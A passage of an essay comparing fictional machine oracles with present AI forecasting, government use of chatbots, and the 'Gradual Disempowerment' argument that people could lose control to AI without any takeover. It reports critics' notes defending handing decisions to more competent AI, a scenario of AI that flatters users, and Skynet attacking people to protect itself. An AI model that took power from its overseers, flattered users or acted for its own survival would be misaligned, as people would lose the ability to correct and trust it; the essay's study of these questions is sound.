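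The first two failures are less complete than they look. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) points out that a handful of corporations control leading AI research, and that the American and Chinese governments support it partly for military reasons. Many products also run on the same few models. Asking five advice programs that all use one model may reveal little more than asking one of them five times.

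A few writers came closer. Murray Leinster put a networked machine in every home, and Asimov imagined computers too complicated for anyone to check. But a fair assessment of the genre should also include its wrong predictions, such as Wyndham's use of punched cards in 2044.

Many of these stories were warnings, and a warning that people heed will look like a failed prediction. The fact that no computer has seized the world's missiles is therefore not a fair reason to call *Colossus* wrong. Crediting the novel with preventing this would also be rash without evidence that it changed a decision about who controls the missiles.

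### A record that anyone can check

The computers in Dick's "The Variable Man" give the odds of winning a war and revise them as news comes in. AI programs now estimate similar odds for elections, oil prices and epidemics, and forecasting tournaments compare their accuracy with people's. Entrants give their probabilities before anyone knows the outcome, so a program can't have memorised the answer.

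Metaculus (2026), a company that runs forecasting tournaments, reported in February that people were still ahead and projected that AI might overtake its professional forecasters by the middle of 2027. The gap was closing faster than projected. In a tournament from January to April, Metaculus compared a team of the best programs with ten professionals on 99 questions, combining the forecasts within each team. On its scale, zero means the teams did equally well. The programs scored −1.25, compared with −20.03 in the second quarter of 2025. The 95 per cent confidence interval ran from −4.87 to 2.37, so the remaining difference could be due to chance.

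The professionals were more accurate on 64 per cent of the questions, but when the programs were more accurate, the margin was often larger. Individually, nine of the ten professionals outscored every program. Against the professional team, the best program scored −4.51 alone, while teams of two to ten programs scored around −2. The difference is small and uncertain, but it gives some support to combining the answers of several machines. Adding weaker programs eventually made the forecasts worse.

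On 5 September AI programs came first, second and fifth in the Metaculus Cup, an open forecasting contest with hundreds of entrants. According to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, the winner's developer, Jeffrey Liang, spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it. Vonnegut's fictional computer EPICAC cost $776 million. However, the people who enter the contest are not necessarily the best forecasters in the world, and it covers only four months. In Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), a forecaster who works with one of the start-ups compares such results to exhibition matches.

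The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, published in July, makes a stronger claim. (Superforecasters are people with an exceptional record of accurate forecasts.) Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the human scores come from a single exercise in 2024, so the programs are being compared with people who last took part two years ago. Good Judgment's business is human forecasting, which gives it a reason to object, but it is right that the comparison depends on statistics to account for the gap.

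Some of the benchmark's questions come from prediction markets, where people bet on events and the price serves as a forecast. Each entrant sees the price before forecasting. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) examined 527 entrants and found that none had reliably beaten the price. The analysis allowed for the number of tests, because with a 5 per cent chance of a false success on each, about 26 entrants would seem to succeed by luck. The median superforecaster did not pass either, so the limit applies to people as well as machines.

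The larger gap is between these questions and the ones people bring to a machine oracle, such as what will happen if a government adopts a policy. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that AI did significantly worse on conditional questions when the Forecasting Research Institute tested it about a year earlier. Experts there thought it had improved but was still worse than the best people.

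Even an accurate answer to such a question can mislead. Suppose a government evacuates the coast only before severe storms, and 50 people die on average when it does. In milder storms it leaves everyone at home, and 5 die. A program could correctly forecast 50 deaths if the government orders an evacuation and 5 if it doesn't. A minister who took this as advice would never evacuate anyone, although a severe storm would kill 500 people if they all stayed. He needs to know what effect an evacuation would have, and a good record of forecasting oil prices doesn't show that the program can predict this.

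### Governments that ask

Some governments already consult AI. The Straits Times' *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* reports that Mantic, a British forecasting company, has worked for the British government, but it doesn't name any decision that the forecasts affected.

Other cases are better known. In August 2025 the Swedish prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, told the newspaper *Dagens industri* that he often used chatbots for a second opinion. This is advice in the ordinary sense, since he can ignore it, but voters can't tell when he has followed it. In June 2025 ProPublica reported that the US government had used an AI program to pick out Department of Veterans Affairs contracts that it might cancel. The program read only the first 10,000 characters of each contract and wrongly valued many of them at $34 million. Its programmer said he would never recommend simply following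 its output.

Albania came closest to the language of the stories. In September 2025 its prime minister, Edi Rama, presented an AI "minister" called Diella and promised that it would make public tenders completely free of corruption. The promise has some basis, because nobody can bribe a program, but companies could still bribe the officials who decide which qualities of a bid the program should reward.

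None of these machines rules anyone. The American case is closer to "The Machine That Won the War" than to *Colossus*, because the danger lay in officials acting on poor output. These examples are also weak evidence of how common the practice is, since governments do not have to disclose every question they ask a chatbot.

### Losing control without a ruling machine

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that humanity could lose control of its future without any AI trying to seize it. One of the six researchers, Deger Turan, also runs Metaculus. Their argument has six steps:

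1. Economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well at present, but nothing guarantees that they will continue to.
2. People keep them that way partly on purpose, by voting or choosing what to buy, and partly because these systems need human work and thought.
3. If AI does the work, the systems need people less, and both kinds of influence weaken.
4. The systems already reward some things that are bad for people, and AI may pursue those rewards more effectively.
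5. The systems affect one another, so a failure in one can spread to the rest.
6. People could therefore lose any real influence over events, and perhaps even the means to feed themselves.

The second step is the most original. A government needs taxpayers, soldiers and officials, and they can refuse to co-operate. Kulveit and colleagues cite states that live on oil revenue and have less need to listen to their citizens. Suppose taxes on wages bring in 60 of every 100 pounds a government receives. If it lets its workers fall ill, it soon runs short of money. If taxes on AI companies bring in 95 of every 100 pounds instead, it can neglect the same workers and lose little revenue, even if its ministers are no crueller than before.

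Competition makes the process hard to stop. A company that has people check every decision may lose business to one that doesn't, and a country that holds back may fall behind its rivals. Remedies can also backfire. If a state taxes AI and pays everyone an income, people come to rely on the state for money when it no longer needs them.

Parts of this argument appear in the fiction. Underhill's refusal of the humanoids in "With Folded Hands" stops mattering once his neighbours and his bank accept them. Forster's Central Committee gives way to pressures that nobody can trace. Kulveit and colleagues also expect politicians to ask AI which laws to pass and how to write them, so that elections continue but matter less. This resembles the way computers in the stories go from giving advice to giving orders.

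However, nearly all the stories have a single, identifiable machine in a known place. Characters can ask whether it means well, and William Barris can bomb it. *Gradual Disempowerment* describes a situation in which every AI might do what its owner asked while society as a whole drifted away from what people want. There would be no single machine to destroy, and a company that switched off its own AI might only lose its customers to a rival.

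Asimov's Machines treat people well because of the Laws of Robotics, so a reader worries about whether the Laws will hold. Kulveit and colleagues trace much of the good treatment people get today to their being needed, which the fiction takes for granted. Even Colossus needs engineers to build its successor, and a machine that needed nobody would have less reason to keep people alive.

### The critics of gradual disempowerment

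*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, accepts much of this but doubts that everyone would lose power. People would no longer earn wages, but they would still own the companies and could tax whatever the AI systems earned. A few owners and officials might become enormously powerful. They would have truthful AI advisers to warn them before they lost control, and would be few enough to reach an agreement. The notes put the chance that everyone loses power, even though engineers have made AI reliably do what people want, at about a tenth of the chance of either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI, though this figure is a guess.

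Kulveit replied to this kind of criticism in *Gradual Disempowerment Shell Games and Flinches* (2025), arguing that critics look to the state to rescue the economy and to culture to rescue the state, when all three are coming to depend less on people at the same time. This answers the point about taxes well, because a government that doesn't need its citizens still has to choose to tax AI for their benefit. It is a weaker answer to the point about a small elite, who would keep control of the government, though the difference may not matter much to everybody else.

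The notes include a scenario in which truthful advice fails because most people prefer AI that flatters them and plays down the danger, even though truthful systems are also on sale.

The notes also defend handing decisions to AI that has the same goals as people and is more competent than they are, and compare human control to letting a ten-year-old make big decisions. Susan Calvin would have agreed. But parents lose their authority when the child grows up, and a court can take it away from a bad parent sooner. The comparison justifies a permanent transfer of power only if humanity will never grow up, and it does not explain who could remove a bad AI.

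Jedlička criticises gradual scenarios for leaving out opposition. He argues that the feedback in them only ever makes matters worse, whereas real people form movements, change their minds and fight. He adds that the most serious disruptions may come from people's reactions to the expected arrival of advanced AI, as well as from the AI itself. His criticism is partly unfair to Kulveit and colleagues, who do ask why people wouldn't notice and stop the process, and warn that AI could help a state suppress protest. But they say little about who would protest or what the protesters would want.

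The fiction is better on resistance to the machines. Asimov has the Society for Humanity, Dick has the Healers, and even Multivac's last five million subjects have a Congress that complains. The writers needed opponents for their plots, so they had to think about what resistance would look like and how a machine might deal with it.

### Who took ideas from the fiction

The case for influence is strongest for Asimov. Reed, Grieman and Early (2021), in *Non-Asimov Explanations Regulating AI through Transparency*, note that when a doctor gets a diagnosis wrong, a court wants to know how she reached it. They call a similar account of a machine's reasoning an "Asimov explanation". Asimov's robot stories usually provide one, because a character works out what the robot was thinking. Reed and colleagues argue that the stories taught people to expect such explanations, and that lawmakers now demand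 them. Many AI systems can't be explained this way, because a decision might depend on whether each of thousands of dots in a picture was brighter than a certain value.

The account is plausible, but Reed and colleagues assert the influence without testing it. Courts demanded explanations from doctors long before Asimov, and would probably have demanded them from machines without him. Reed and colleagues do cite one piece of firmer evidence, a 2016 European Parliament draft report on robots. It mentions Asimov's Laws by name and says they should apply to designers, producers and operators, because nobody can convert them into machine code. The drafters clearly knew the stories, but this doesn't show that the stories changed any rule.

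The effect must also depend on which story people remember. In "The Evitable Conflict" the research director says no human can check the Machines, and the Machine declines to explain its figures. A lawmaker who had that story in mind would not have expected explanations to be easy.

Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal of the University of Cambridge surveyed a wider range of works, 300 in all, both fiction and non-fiction, in "Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality" (2019). They identified four hopes, each paired with a fear. The hope of a life without work, for example, goes with the fear of becoming useless. They argued that such ideas, even when they have little to do with the real technology, can affect how people develop and regulate AI.

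For "Scary Robots" (2019), they and Kate Coughlan put the eight ideas to 1,078 people in Britain. Only two, easier lives and longer lives, produced more excitement than concern. The survey shows that the public shares the fears in the stories, but not that the stories caused those fears. A clerk may fear for his job because a machine has replaced a colleague, and a novelist may be writing about the same event. To test whether stories affect opinions, researchers could give one to a randomly chosen half of a group and compare the two halves' opinions some months later.

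There is no direct evidence that these stories influenced *Gradual Disempowerment*. Its survey of earlier work covers philosophers, economists and AI researchers but mentions no fiction. This isn't conclusive, since researchers seldom cite the fiction they read as teenagers.

Fiction can now influence the machines themselves. *SciFi-Benchmark* (Sermanet, Majumdar and Sindhwani, 2025) used a language model to recall the decisions that AIs and robots make in 824 works, including some non-fiction. The model turned these decisions into questions with several possible answers, and wrote rules that would prevent the bad ones. People then judged some of the answers. The machines in the original works had done what people wanted 21.2 per cent of the time. A current model chose acceptable answers 79.4 per cent of the time, and 95.8 per cent when given rules drawn from the fiction.

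The researchers tested the model with and without the rules, so they could measure the rules' influence directly. But choosing the kind answer from a list is much easier than behaving well when no answers are supplied. The fictional machines' low score is also weak evidence of what writers expected from real machines, because a plot needs something to go wrong.

The model's recall was also unreliable. In *The Terminator* (1984), the defence computer Skynet attacks people because it sees them as a threat to itself. In the model's version, logic led Skynet to attack in order to preserve life on the planet. This made Skynet a computer that believed it was doing good, which is closer to the computers in 1950s stories. Sermanet and colleagues think such errors don't matter for their purpose, because the invented dilemma is just as hard, but anyone who wanted to know what the original works contained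 would have to read or watch them.

### Whether fiction misdirects attention

Falk complains that public debate suffers from "Frankenstein Syndrome", the fear that AI will become superhuman and escape control. He thinks this distracts people from stupid machines that are already in use. His example is GoogLeNet, a program that sorts pictures into 1,000 categories. It did well on its test, but it cannot recognise when a picture belongs in none of those categories, and confidently gives an absurd answer. Multivac, by contrast, could report that it had insufficient data.

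The complaint has some force against HAL and Colossus, which are far better known than any story about a bad computer. But Falk's own remedy is more literature. In Edmund Spenser's *The Faerie Queene* (1590–96), the knight Artegall has an iron servant, Talus, who punishes every offence with the same violence. Artegall pities one prisoner, Munera, but lets Talus cut off her hands and feet. By the end he sends Talus out alone to punish a whole country. Talus is obedient and has no ambitions, and the harm comes from Artegall, who has stopped paying attention.

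Stories about machine oracles also include this danger. Leiber's Maizie has a man inside it, and the Multivac credited with winning a war in Asimov's story barely works. If readers mostly remember the superhuman computers, they are partly to blame, as are the film studios that chose which stories to adapt.

Falk also doesn't show that one fear crowds out the other. He cites bestselling books and superhero films, which are good evidence that superintelligence is a popular subject. To show that it distracts people, he would need evidence that worrying about killer robots made them pay less attention to, for example, a faulty program at their bank, when it might equally well have made them pay more.

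### Choosing the stories that fit

A more serious objection is that anyone who looks back from 2026 will pick out the stories that happen to match. Suppose each of the 225 works in Warrick's survey contains one idea about computers, and each idea has a 2 per cent chance of resembling present events by luck. The chance that none matches is 0.98 to the power of 225, or about 1 per cent. On average four or five would match, and a critic who described only those could make the whole genre look prophetic.

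This is a strong reason to distrust claims of prediction, but a weaker reason to distrust claims that a writer stated a problem early, because a writer is much more likely to arrive by luck at a familiar-looking machine than at a worked-out argument. Byerley objects that people have lost control of their future, and Calvin replies that they never had it. They are discussing a real question, whether or not anybody ever builds the Machines.

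Hindsight can still affect which problems look important. *Gradual Disempowerment* makes Forster's Committee and Underhill's bank seem significant, but a comparison with a paper on biological weapons would have drawn attention to other stories or to none. A large sample doesn't automatically solve this. Sermanet and colleagues asked their model to list works in which a machine makes a good or bad decision, and it could list only works it could reproduce from its training, which probably favours famous ones.

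A fairer test would start with a list of stories compiled before the outcome was known, such as Ascher's survey of 1962. One group of readers would write down the problem each story raises. A second group, without seeing the titles or dates, would try to match those problems to present arguments about AI. This group would also receive problems from detective stories or westerns of the same years, to show how many matches occur by chance.
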